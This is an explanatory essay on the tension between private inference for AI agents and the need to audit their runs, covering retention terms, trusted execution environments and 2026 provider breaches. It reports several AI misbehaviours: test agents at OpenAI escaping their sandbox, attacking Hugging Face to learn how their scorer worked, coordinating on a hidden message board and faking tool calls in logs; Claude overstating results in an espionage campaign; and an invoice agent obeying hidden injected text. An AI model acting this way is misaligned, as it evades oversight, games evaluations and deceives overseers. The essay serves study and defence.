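# Private AI agents and the need to audit what they do

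## What an agent records and who might read it

An AI agent is a system built around an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as web search, email, program code or payments. A person might ask an agent to plan a trip and buy the tickets, and a company might have one sort its mail and pay its bills. These tasks require access to private data, much of which passes through the computers of the company that runs the model. Many users and businesses want agents whose operators cannot see this data. But agent suppliers, people harmed by agents and public authorities want a reliable record of what agents did.

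*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) describes what can go wrong when a messaging platform can read its users' messages: hackers may break in, an employee may look, or a government or business partner may ask for a copy. A company that runs agents faces the same dangers with a wider range of material. How much this matters depends on the task. *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), contrasts summarizing last season's television show with helping to collate research on human rights abuses.

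One reason to keep records is that agents go wrong. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list agents that can be hijacked by hostile text, do not follow instructions, or comply with malicious users. Software can also log its own work in more detail than a human assistant would. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) treats this as an opportunity, and argues that without such visibility consumers will hesitate to trust agents with anything consequential and policymakers will have no assurance that agents operate safely. South (2025), in *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, accepts the demands for both privacy and auditing, acknowledges that they can conflict, and expects technology to resolve much of the conflict.

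### From a conversation to a run

In an ordinary chat with an AI model, the user types most of what the provider receives and reads everything that comes back. One question and one answer may be enough to explain a failure. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which gathered the views of 23 experts on security incidents, describes an agent's run as a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory accesses and effects on other systems, any of which may contain the cause of a failure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that a run can take anything from a handful of model calls to thousands of steps, sometimes with sub-agents working in parallel. A run may last for hours with nobody watching. Most of the text in it comes from files, web pages and emails that the user may never open, and many of the people who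 wrote that text or appear in it do not know that an agent is involved.

The full record of an agent's run, called its trace, contains the instructions, the data the agent read, the model's outputs, and each tool call with its result. The outputs include the model's written reasoning, which often reveals a plan before the agent acts on it. Pustozerova and colleagues would add every change to the agent's stored memory and the identity under which it made each call. Metadata is everything about an interaction other than its content, such as the time, the account, the tool, and the amount of data moved. Metadata might show that an agent fetched 200 kilobytes from a mailbox at 9:14, while the trace would include the email itself.

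An agent's run also leaves records with third parties. The bank logs the payment, the airline logs the booking, and the website logs the visit. EFF warns that add-ons and connected services usually have their own privacy practices, and the large AI providers disclaim responsibility for them. OpenAI, for example, tells developers that any data an agent sends to a third-party service falls under that service's retention policy. All of these records would remain even if the AI provider were perfectly private.

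### Private from whom

The word "private" is vague here unless we specify who must not see the information. The user is the person the agent acts for. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, often the user's employer, and the provider is the company that runs the model. Other parties include the outside services the agent calls, the state, and intruders who break into any of these. One company can fill several roles, as when a provider offers its own agent directly to the public.

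As *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) explains, an agent's operator can in principle see all its inputs and outputs, while a service the agent calls sees only its own exchanges with the agent. A hotel website sees the booking but not the medical appointment that prompted the trip. The state mostly sees what it can obtain from others. An employee may accept the provider processing a draft resignation letter but strongly object to the employer reading it, while the employer may object just as strongly to the provider processing a merger plan.

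End-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and Signal use, lets only the sender and the intended recipient read a message, so it is private even from the platform that carries it. Knodel and colleagues stress that this guarantee is strict, because outsiders must be unable to learn anything about the content, including its first letter or whether it contains a given word. They also stress that it is narrow, because it covers only content and the platform can still see who writes to whom and when. Agents complicate this guarantee because the model has to read the content to act on it. When the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider's machine becomes one of the ends, unless special hardware or cryptography shuts the operator out.

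### Existence, custody, access and duration

Whether an agent's record exists, who holds it, who may read it, and how long it lasts are four separate facts, but people often confuse them when arguing about agent records. Providers' current terms show how little one of these facts can reveal about the others.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider promises not to keep prompts and responses after it has processed a request. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a policy page for developers, makes this promise but lists exceptions. If automated systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep its contents for up to two years. Even where it stores no content, Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers, programs that sort requests by apparent risk. ZDR is harder to offer for agents, because an agent that works for hours has to store its progress somewhere. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI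 offers ZDR for the agent sessions it hosts, and those transcripts stay until the customer deletes them. Customers who host Anthropic's agent sessions themselves can have ZDR, but then they store the transcripts themselves.

Custody means physically holding a record and controlling the keys to it. Anthropic requires data from its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, wherever customers use them. Anthropic holds the data when customers use its own service. When they use the models through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, the data stays in Amazon's environment. Under a newer arrangement for eligible organisations, sealed safety data goes into the customer's own storage. The location of the data affects where someone would have to go to subpoena or steal it, and where a careless administrator could expose it.

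A company can hold records under different rules about who may read them. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular customers and models and apply one of two substitutes. Under one, its staff may review content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation. Under the other, OpenAI keeps the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and excludes human reviewers unless the law requires otherwise.

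OpenAI keeps its business customers' compliance logs for 30 days, and customers who want them for longer must keep downloading copies. Anthropic's compliance tools capture sessions from employees' own machines and keep them for six years by default. A shorter period limits what a thief can take, but some attacks develop slowly. Pustozerova and colleagues note that an attacker can corrupt an agent's memory a little at a time, and that even the six months EU law requires for certain logs may run out before anyone notices.

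### Three purposes of an audit

People who ask for agents to be "auditable" may want different things. South's definition of auditability includes checking that systems behave as expected, tracing harm when it occurs and establishing who is accountable. These tasks differ in how much of the record is needed, when it is needed and who reads it.

Continuous monitoring covers all runs, or a large sample, before anyone knows which of them matters. It has to work quickly enough to interrupt a theft or an attack. Software does most of the reading and may produce only a single alert. Some misuse shows only across several related requests that are each harmless alone, which is a reason to keep information about earlier requests. Providers disagree about whether detecting this misuse requires retaining customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data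 logs* (2026) describes Anthropic's 30-day retention requirement and an OpenAI system meant to find such patterns without retaining the data.

Reconstruction starts from a known harm and examines one run, or a few, in depth to find the cause. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into faults in how developers built the system, conditions it met in use, and errors in how the model handled them. Logs of the surrounding software help to reveal the development faults, outside text such as a web page shows the conditions, and the model's reasoning is relevant to all three. This material has to be logged during the run, before there is any incident to investigate, because the text that misled an agent may not exist afterwards. Ezell and colleagues accept that zero retention may rule out a full inquiry, and suggest that providers limit the problem by being strict about which customers get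 it. Reconstruction does not require an organisation to publish its logs. Pustozerova and colleagues separate the evidence that an organisation logs from the part it later discloses, partly because an attacker could provoke an incident to force a competitor's secrets into a report.

In a lawful investigation, police, courts and regulators can compel people to hand over an agent's records, even though neither the user nor the provider chose them as readers. The person under suspicion may hold the records, and an agent that an attacker has taken over might edit its own logs. The evidence therefore has to withstand a claim that someone altered it or left part of it out. A company can often fix a fault despite a gap in the log, but a defence lawyer would challenge that gap.

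### An invented case: the forged invoice

Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The finance manager has told the agent to pay invoices from known suppliers as they fall due, up to $50,000 each, and to ask about anything unusual. An email arrives that appears to come from the company's timber merchant. It contains an invoice for $38,400 with new bank details, and text, invisible to a human reader, saying that the finance manager has already approved the change. The agent pays the invoice, and forty days later the real merchant calls to ask for its money.

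| Step in the run | What the trace holds | What metadata shows | Outside service with its own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The manager's wording, including the limit | Which account gave an instruction, and when | None |
| Reading the mail | The email and invoice as the software received them, hidden line included | One call to the mail tool; 200 kilobytes returned | Email host |
| Checking the supplier | The merchant's old bank details, which do not match | Two calls to the accounting tool | Accounting software company |
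| Reasoning | Text in which the model takes the hidden line for the manager's approval | One model call and its length | None |
| Payment | Payee, account number, amount, the bank's reply | One successful call to the payment tool at 9:16 | Bank |

The metadata is enough to show that the agent paid, since it records one successful payment call at 9:16. The bank's statement gives the amount and the account, so nobody has to open an email.

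It is harder to tell whose authority the agent acted on. Metadata can show which credentials it used, and Pustozerova and colleagues would want to know whether it was borrowing the manager's permissions or acting under its own identity. Metadata can also show whether a person clicked "approve", but not whether the manager's instruction covered this payment. For that, an investigator needs either the wording of the instruction, which is a small piece of the trace, or a permission that the company stored in structured form, with a spending limit and a list of approved accounts.

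An investigator needs the full trace, at least from the arrival of the email to the payment, to find out what text led the agent to pay. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, someone plants text where an agent will read it so that the agent follows their instructions instead of the user's. Attackers already use it for money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. In October 2026, Sublime Security, an email security company, described an invoice fraud campaign with instructions for email agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) explains that the attackers wrote those instructions in characters that mail programs do not display. A screenshot of such an email would show an ordinary invoice, so the investigator needs the text exactly as the software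 received it.

Ezell and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about EchoLeak, a flaw that could let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. The public notices explained roughly what happened, but the researchers argue that investigators would need the email itself, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to establish why Copilot complied. The reasoning is imperfect evidence, because a model's written account of its thinking does not always match the process that produced its action.

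If the provider kept its copy for thirty days, that copy is gone after forty, and under zero retention it may never have existed. The furniture maker can still prove the payment from its bank statement, but it can explain the payment only from whatever it stored itself.

Even a complete trace from one company cannot show whether the same thing has happened elsewhere. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million scam emails whose sender posed as the chief executives of many companies and asked their accounts departments for nearly $50,000 each, with a fabricated invoice attached. Any one target would have seen a few odd messages. To recognise a campaign, someone has to compare what reached many organisations. For agents, the obvious candidate is the provider, because its models handle runs for thousands of customers. The provider may not need every trace in full, since a bank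 account number or a distinctive hidden sentence that recurs in several traces could be enough. But a person or program must still be able to search for it across customers who have no reason to show one another their mail.

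## What private inference hides and what it cannot hide

Private inference means running a model on a user's data without letting the company that runs the model read the data. A provider that can't read what its customers send can't look for one scam across thousands of them. Most services that offer private inference use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Before sending a prompt, the user's software needs evidence that the isolation exists and that the right program is running inside it. This evidence comes from attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the code in the TEE.

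### From attestation to answer

Before any user sends a request, the provider publishes the system's source code and a fingerprint of the finished program, a short string that changes if anyone alters the program. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes the remaining steps. The user's software, called the client, requests an attestation from the server and compares the fingerprint in it with the published one. If the two match, the client encrypts the prompt so that only the code inside the TEE can read it. A reseller in between can pass the encrypted prompt along but cannot read it. Inside the TEE, one program decrypts the prompt and hands it to a second program, which runs the model on a graphics processor (GPU). The answer travels back encrypted, and the machine is meant to discard its working copies.

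A careful client makes several checks before it sends any data. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes those made by a journal app from the small company sol pbc. The app verifies AMD's signature on the processor's report and Nvidia's evidence for the GPU. It requests a fresh statement of what the machine booted, because an impostor could otherwise replay an old but genuine attestation. It rejects chips whose built-in software is below a minimum version, which matters because chips with known flaws have passed attestation months after researchers disclosed the flaws. It also confirms that the encrypted connection ends inside the machine it has just checked. If any check fails, the app sends nothing. The expected fingerprints are built into the app, so sol pbc cannot change what the app accepts without visibly shipping everyone a new version.

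These checks make private inference stronger than ordinary zero data retention, which gives the client nothing to verify, but they cannot confirm that data is deleted. An attestation shows which program started, and jer and extro acknowledge that the hardware evidence does not show what the program does afterwards. The model server in their own service caches recent prompts to speed up repeated work, and when they wrote, the prompts stayed in the cache until newer data replaced them or the machine restarted. A customer who had verified every signature without reading the code would have had no reason to suspect this. The company disclosed the problem and plans to fix it.

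Some metadata also stays visible. On sol pbc's service, anyone watching the network can see the size and timing of each piece of an answer, and the company sees the customer's network address and credential at each connection. An eavesdropper can also record the encrypted traffic and decrypt it later if a way to break the encryption is found, even if the server has deleted its own copy. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency warned that adversaries already do this. Its statement, quoted in Schneier (2026), *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, adds that leading AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. sol pbc has not yet adopted encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and lists this among its known gaps.

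### Other ways to compute on private data

Users of a TEE still have to trust a company. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes TEEs as separating whoever runs the chip from whoever secures it. A user who distrusts the cloud company therefore has to trust AMD, Intel or Nvidia.

Running the model on the user's own device avoids both. jer and extro would prefer this for all their customers, and offer the cloud service only because some computers are too old to run even their small model. For harder work, the limit is the local model's ability. The commentary *Trustworthy privacy for AI*, which compares Apple's and Meta's systems, finds local models adequate for many uses, but its author keeps returning to the most advanced hosted ones. Users have even more reason to want the strongest model available when an agent must carry out a long task without supervision.

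Two cryptographic methods would let a remote server process a user's data without being able to read it. Under homomorphic encryption, the server calculates on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the user can open. Secure multi-party computation splits the data among several servers, ideally run by organisations that will not collude, so that no single server can reconstruct it. Schneier on Security calls both methods expensive and esoteric. Much of the expense comes from the size of modern models. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, performs roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions for every token, or word fragment, it writes. Homomorphic encryption makes each of these operations far slower, and multi-party computation requires the servers to exchange data throughout the calculation.

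A TEE decrypts the data inside the protected hardware and runs the model on the unencrypted data, so it can handle commercial volumes. In the month before 11 November 2026, Phala, a company that sells only TEE-based inference, received between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many hosting companies. Miller estimates that TEE specialists still handle only 0.5% or less of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day.

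| Method | What the user must trust | Cost for a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the user's device | The device, its operating system and the installed software | No server is needed, but the device limits the size of the model |
| TEE on a server | The chip makers, the code inside the TEE and the people who check that code | Low enough for tens of billions of tokens a day in 2026 |
| Homomorphic encryption | The mathematics and the user's own software | Very high, because every operation works on encrypted numbers |
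| Multi-party computation | The mathematics, and that the server operators do not conspire | Very high, because the servers must exchange data throughout |

### The systems in use

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. The phone encrypts the request for a dedicated server that is built with Apple's own chips and designed to keep nothing after it answers. In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's hardware for a new version of its assistant Siri, which uses Google's Gemini models. The cryptographer Matthew Green found Apple's description of the extension vague. On his reading, Apple would rely mainly on the confidential computing that Google already runs in its data centres, and would add its own layer to control which models run there. He still thought the arrangement was probably good enough to keep both companies away from users'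 data.

*The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) covers two uses of Meta's system, Private Processing. Incognito Chat, which appeared in May 2026, is a text-only way to talk to Meta's AI. Side Chat, which Meta has announced, would let users call on the AI privately inside an existing WhatsApp conversation. Both run on AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs. In September Meta extended the system to its AI glasses. *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two measures that protect metadata as well as content. An outside company relays the traffic, and anonymous credentials keep Meta from tying a request to an account. Meta also records every version of the protected software in a public ledger that it can add to but not rewrite, and the glasses will not connect to a machine whose software does not match the ledger.

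The glasses have to store memories, but a system that wipes everything cannot keep them. The TEE therefore encrypts each memory with a key from the user before the data leaves it. Meta stores the encrypted copy, and the user's device supplies the key again when the memory is needed. An agent could save its progress the same way, which would make zero retention easier to offer for long tasks. However, the protection also makes faults harder to fix because, as Pogorelec notes, Meta's engineers cannot inspect the machine's memory.

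The browser company Brave launched a beta version of private inference for its assistant Leo in October 2026, using machines run by the hosting company NEAR AI. *Никакой магии, чистый хардварный параноический кайф* (Antipov, 2026), an article in Russian, explains how the design divides information between the two companies. Brave's gateway can read the user's network address but not the message, while NEAR AI's machine receives the message without the address. The conversation history stays on the user's device, which encrypts all of it again for each new question. Brave's servers currently check the attestation on the browser's behalf. Users must trust Brave to do this honestly, because a browser that does not verify the encryption key itself could not detect a false key supplied by Brave. The attestation also does not yet prove which model is loaded. Brave plans to fix both problems. The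 encryption also uses a key exchange that a large quantum computer could break, so it is exposed to the traffic recording that the NSA described.

Moxie Marlinspike, who founded Signal, now runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read. He objects in principle to AI companies watching their users, so he rejects the monitoring that other providers treat as a duty. Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, also reports his view that nobody knows whether AI can break encryption.

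OpenAI has moved more slowly. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* quotes an earlier post, written during a legal fight over users' chats, in which OpenAI put client-side encryption for ChatGPT on its long-term roadmap. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published technical papers in this area. OpenAI's described Private Safety Processing, a design for automated monitoring. OpenAI does not yet offer a service whose attestation customers can check, so they still depend on its retention terms.

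### The business dinner

All of these systems aim to keep data from the party that runs the model. In June 2026, the day after Apple announced the new Siri, Green argued that this party is only a small part of the problem with agents. In Green's example, a user asks an agent to arrange a business dinner for six. The agent searches the user's messages to learn when everyone is free and what they can eat, and finds that one guest, Mike, is allergic to Szechuan peppercorn. It then looks for a restaurant with a free table, books it and sends the invitations.

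The argument has five steps:

1. A useful agent needs wide access to private data. The user hired it, in effect, to avoid typing in everyone's schedules and allergies again.
2. Private inference protects this data from the company running the model while the model works on it. Green accepts that it probably does so.
3. The agent cannot arrange the dinner without contacting outsiders, including a search engine or a second AI model, the restaurant and the guests.
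4. Every message to an outsider reveals something, and the agent decides how much. An efficient agent might send thirty facts about the guests to a more powerful model that is not private, and ask it to choose a restaurant.
5. Cryptography can hide a message from everyone except its recipient. It cannot determine what the agent ought to tell the recipient.

The user's privacy therefore depends on the agent's discretion and on whoever can influence the agent. In Green's example, the user's private conversations also reveal that Mike is having an affair. A TEE would keep this from the provider, but it would not stop the agent from mentioning the affair in a question about the seating plan.

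Green worries about three parties who might influence the agent. The company that designs it may also run a search engine and sell advertising, and would profit from agent queries that reveal a lot. Strangers can send the agent text that manipulates it, and a perfect TEE would not have stopped the furniture maker's agent from paying the forged invoice. A government could require agents to report suspicious behaviour. Green observes that an informer differs from a helpful agent mostly in its instructions, and perhaps in a little extra training.

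Brave's assistant, Leo, illustrates the third and fourth steps. When Leo needs information from the web, the model sends a query from inside the TEE to Brave's search service. Brave says that this does not disclose the conversation's text, and that the query comes from the server's IP address, not the user's. But the search service must receive the query, and a query about a rare illness in a small town may identify someone even without the user's IP address.

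The fifth step is true of cryptography, but ordinary software can restrict an agent in ways cryptography cannot. A provider can limit the recipients an agent may contact, or ask the user to approve each message, and an attestation could then show that the restriction was part of the running code. Green mentions a "lockdown mode" that OpenAI had just released, which stops ChatGPT from searching the web because a search might leak a sensitive document. This protects data but makes the assistant less useful. Finer rules still have the problem Green describes, since a list of approved recipients can block messages to strangers but cannot stop a message to the restaurant from revealing too much about Mike.

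A reader commenting on Green's post disputed its description of Apple's system. The reader said that the phone plans the steps of a task and calls on cloud models only when it needs them. The reader also said that Siri's general knowledge comes from an index that Apple compiles from the web in advance, and that neither the phone's models nor the cloud models can reach the open internet. If this is correct, no search engine would receive the dinner query.

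The commenter gave no sources, attributed the details to a private briefing for journalists, and was still waiting for a technical paper from Apple. Apple's guarantees for Private Cloud Compute cover encryption, deletion and the exclusion of Apple's staff. These could all hold whether or not the agent can use the web, so they neither confirm nor contradict the comment. Five months later the documentation was still thin. Whittaker (2026) writes in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* that Signal's developers spent considerable time on forensic investigations of iOS and Android to find out how the new assistants get data from apps.

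Even if the comment is accurate, it answers only part of the argument. The commenter could not explain how Siri would book a table without the internet, and guessed that apps already on the phone would do it. The booking app, as the outsider, would then learn the time, the party size and perhaps the allergy, and the invitations would still go to the guests.

### When the agent reads an encrypted chat

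Messages raise a further difficulty because they belong to more than one person. The user may be happy for an agent to read a conversation with Mike, but Mike has not agreed to it.

In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for EFF in September 2026, Portnoy and Klosowski point out that end-to-end encryption cannot guarantee what happens to a message once it arrives on a phone. They are less worried about AI features that run entirely on the device than about those that send the content to a company's server, and they do not accept that using a TEE there removes this concern. De Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues also stress in *AI Assistants* that TEEs and end-to-end encryption give different guarantees, and that one cannot simply replace the other.

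*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, which summarises a critique of Meta's Private Processing published by the American Civil Liberties Union, calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing shaky, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. It recommends that people who want AI in their chats run it on their own machines. Recent attacks on Intel and AMD chips support this concern. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a defence of the technology, points out that these products were never meant to resist someone with physical access to the machine. A company that runs its own data centres has that access. Meta's design makes such an attack less rewarding, because it aims to prevent anyone from singling out one user's data without attacking the whole system. But users still have to trust Meta not to tamper with its own servers, and private inference was supposed to make that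 trust unnecessary.

Signal objects to AI assistants capturing messages on the phone, before any server is involved. Google and Apple now build assistants into their phones that can analyse what is on the screen. Once an assistant has captured a message this way, the encryption that protected it in transit no longer applies. On 20 November 2026 Signal announced that it would block this on Apple's iOS 27, and on versions of Android where it can detect the attempt. It had already blocked Recall, a Microsoft feature that takes regular screenshots on Windows. Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, welcomed the change and noted that the block is on by default.

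Whittaker admits that the block is incomplete. An assistant might still find Signal's content through the phone's file system, and Signal has not been able to offer the block on Apple's desktop computers. On iOS 27, it also stops ordinary screenshots. Users who switch it off expose their contacts' messages as well as their own. Whittaker wants the operating system companies to give developers a simple way to exclude an app from AI access, and to document what their agents do. She does not regard confidential computing as a substitute, because the companies that run it would still decide how much privacy users get.

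The block is effective but crude. A user who wants an agent to find out from Signal when Mike is free cannot allow only that.

### The failures of November 2026

In November 2026, several companies that sold private or zero-retention inference turned out to have leaked data or left a way for someone to take it. The broadest evidence came from HD Moore, a researcher at the industrial security company Dragos. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the team sent AI services about two million prompts containing planted secrets, known as canary tokens. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a security newsletter, adds that the test ran from July to November and that each prompt carried a unique web address and a set of credentials. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use either, so when strangers opened the addresses and tried the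 Amazon cloud credentials, the researchers knew that someone had read the prompts.

Moore found breaches at three providers, as well as services that ignored customers' zero-retention settings. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), OpenRouter dropped the three companies and removed 125 model endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) from its list of those eligible for zero retention. Moore's test measures what happens to data and needs no cooperation from the provider, but it would miss a thief who copied the prompts without using the credentials planted as bait.

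Miller says the three companies were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Phala's inclusion was striking because it runs everything in TEEs. But the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attackers got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE. Miller thinks a properly used TEE would have stopped them. An independent developer had previously reported similar problems at Phala.

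NEAR AI had a different kind of failure in the same month. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) explains that an intruder exploited a flaw in the software that served the models inside the TEE. On 8 November the intruder could have observed requests, including those in confidential mode, as one server processed them. Miller dates the attack to 6–8 November, and adds that NEAR AI had left a sensitive control function without a password and that a second flaw made it reachable from outside. NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a weakness in the software inside the TEE.

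Records that NEAR AI had stored outside the TEE were more exposed. The intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users and retrieved the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents on an older system without TEE protection. Logs also exposed the access keys of two customers. Confidential requests were exposed only if they passed through one server while the intruder was there, but the agents' stored histories were available in full. At Phala, the break-in had happened through a tool for monitoring the system. Anyone who wants to keep more records of agents has to protect both the records and the tools for reading them.

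The third case is a design weakness at the AI service Venice, with no known theft. Venice resells private inference that runs on other companies' machines and describes it as end-to-end encrypted. In November, a researcher known as KTibow reported that part of the information controlling how the answer is encrypted travelled outside the encrypted message and through Venice's own servers. An insider or an intruder on those servers could have altered that information and read the answers.

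### How much an attestation proves

In these accounts, attestation never failed to identify the code inside a TEE, which is its main purpose. At NEAR AI, the code was public and the hardware worked as intended, but the code had a security flaw. At Venice, part of the weakness was in servers that attestation did not cover. Attestation is therefore informative only to the extent that someone has examined the code and everything connected to it.

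Such examinations have been patchy. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that Phala, NEAR AI and Venice share, done by the company zkSecurity in 2025. Volunteers do most of the reviewing. A company called teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July. Its reviewers noticed the missing password in August, but not the two flaws that let the attacker exploit it. Volunteers had also done four reviews of Venice's code since March, including one by Miller, without finding the problem that KTibow reported.

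Before WhatsApp launched its private AI features, the security company Trail of Bits audited them and found several flaws that would have compromised users' privacy, all of which Meta then fixed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that any input the hardware does not measure can become a weakness, because an operator could change it without changing the fingerprint. The auditors also found attestations that had no proof that they were recent.

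Attestation still gives outsiders far more evidence than a promise does. If a provider keeps its attestations and code changes in a public log, anyone can later check which program was running on a particular day. Miller used such records to trace NEAR AI's mistake to specific settings, and teemoon used them to see what its own reviews had missed. A customer who suspects a leak at an ordinary zero-retention provider can do little but plant secrets and wait to see whether they get out, as Moore did.

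But this is evidence about the provider's system, not about what an agent did in a particular run. If the furniture maker had used private inference, an attestation could have shown which program handled the forged invoice, and that the program's published code gave the provider no way to read the invoice. It could not have revealed the hidden line or why the model treated it as true. The TEE would have discarded the trace with everything else.

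## What monitoring and incident response need to know

Most runs end without giving anyone a reason to look at their traces again. The case for keeping records rests on the exceptions, and nobody knows in advance which runs those will be. In outline:

1. Some serious harms become visible only when someone compares many interactions.
2. Comparing them requires keeping their content for a time.
3. Someone other than the user must be able to examine that content.

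This would mean that an AI service capable of such harms should keep content after answering a request and let someone besides the user examine that content.

### Testing the premises

There is good evidence that some harms are visible only across many interactions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each variation had a 1% chance, at least one of 300 would succeed about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Any one of them would look like an odd question that the model refused. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues for the opposite retention policy but agrees on this point. It also gives the examples of attackers who coordinate across accounts and of agents that keep acting after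 someone tells them to stop. Detecting these harms requires different records, however, because one account's history would reveal a best-of-N attack from that account but not a fraud spread over many customers.

It is less clear that detection requires keeping content. A program can count an account's refused requests without storing any of them. It can also store a numerical fingerprint of each prompt, which shows whether two prompts are near-copies, although a detailed fingerprint may reveal part of the text. These methods catch patterns that somebody thought of beforehand. When a new kind of attack appears, investigators need the text of old requests to ask new questions about them.

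Whether someone other than the user has to check an agent's records depends on who is causing the harm. The furniture maker was harmed by a payment its own agent made, and would gladly search its own records. A spy would not report himself, and a provider cannot tell in advance which customers are spies. But an employer, an outside auditor, or a program that sends only an alert could do the checking.

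The three premises don't imply that the provider must hold the records. To keep a suspect from destroying the only copy, someone else has to hold one, but it doesn't have to be the provider. A program could compare customers using records stored in many places, so the provider doesn't need to hold them for that purpose either. OpenAI's planned monitoring leaves content on the customer's infrastructure, and the 30-day copies Anthropic requires can stay with Amazon or Google.

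### An espionage campaign in customer traffic

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks for separate Claude sessions, and each task looked legitimate by itself.

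A monitor that judged each request separately would have had little reason to flag any of them. According to Anthropic, the attack was eventually detected because the activity was sustained. The company's investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as they found them and notifying the affected organisations.

Metadata contributed a lot to this. Thousands of requests arrived at a rate of several per second, too fast for a person to type. Far more data went into Claude than came out as text, so it was evidently analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a reader. Anthropic estimated from the pace, volume and pattern of activity that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

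Metadata could not have revealed the cover story about security testing or the points at which a human read Claude's findings and approved the next stage. Those approvals are the most important evidence for deciding who was responsible. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. The content also showed that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

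Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, not any use the group may have made of other companies' models. It says the evidence suggests that the group handed its access on to other teams. The published account does not give the evidence for the attribution to China. It also leaves out how long the campaign ran before anyone noticed and how far back the stored requests went, so outsiders cannot judge whether a shorter retention period would have worked as well.

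### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out of their isolated test environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research then spent six days on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

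They had two main sources. One was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, that included the models' unedited reasoning. The other was a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised inside a software store they all shared. Its 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

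The investigators learned most by tracing messages to the runs that wrote and read them. One agent had handed out hundreds of assignments, and recipients often passed parts of them on. Of 30 runs picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with this agent. Because the results would help the others, some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task. Someone reading only one of those transcripts could easily have taken this for a malfunction.

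The transcripts also showed why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They did it mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers, and they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Metadata would have shown heavy traffic to Hugging Face under either motive.

Even this much data had gaps. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had identified the right agents for well over 95% of the board's activity but had records of only a little over 90% of it, because some transcripts had lost material. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the team reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that the agent had faked, so the log showed one command while the machine ran another. All the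 fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They also never learned why so many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

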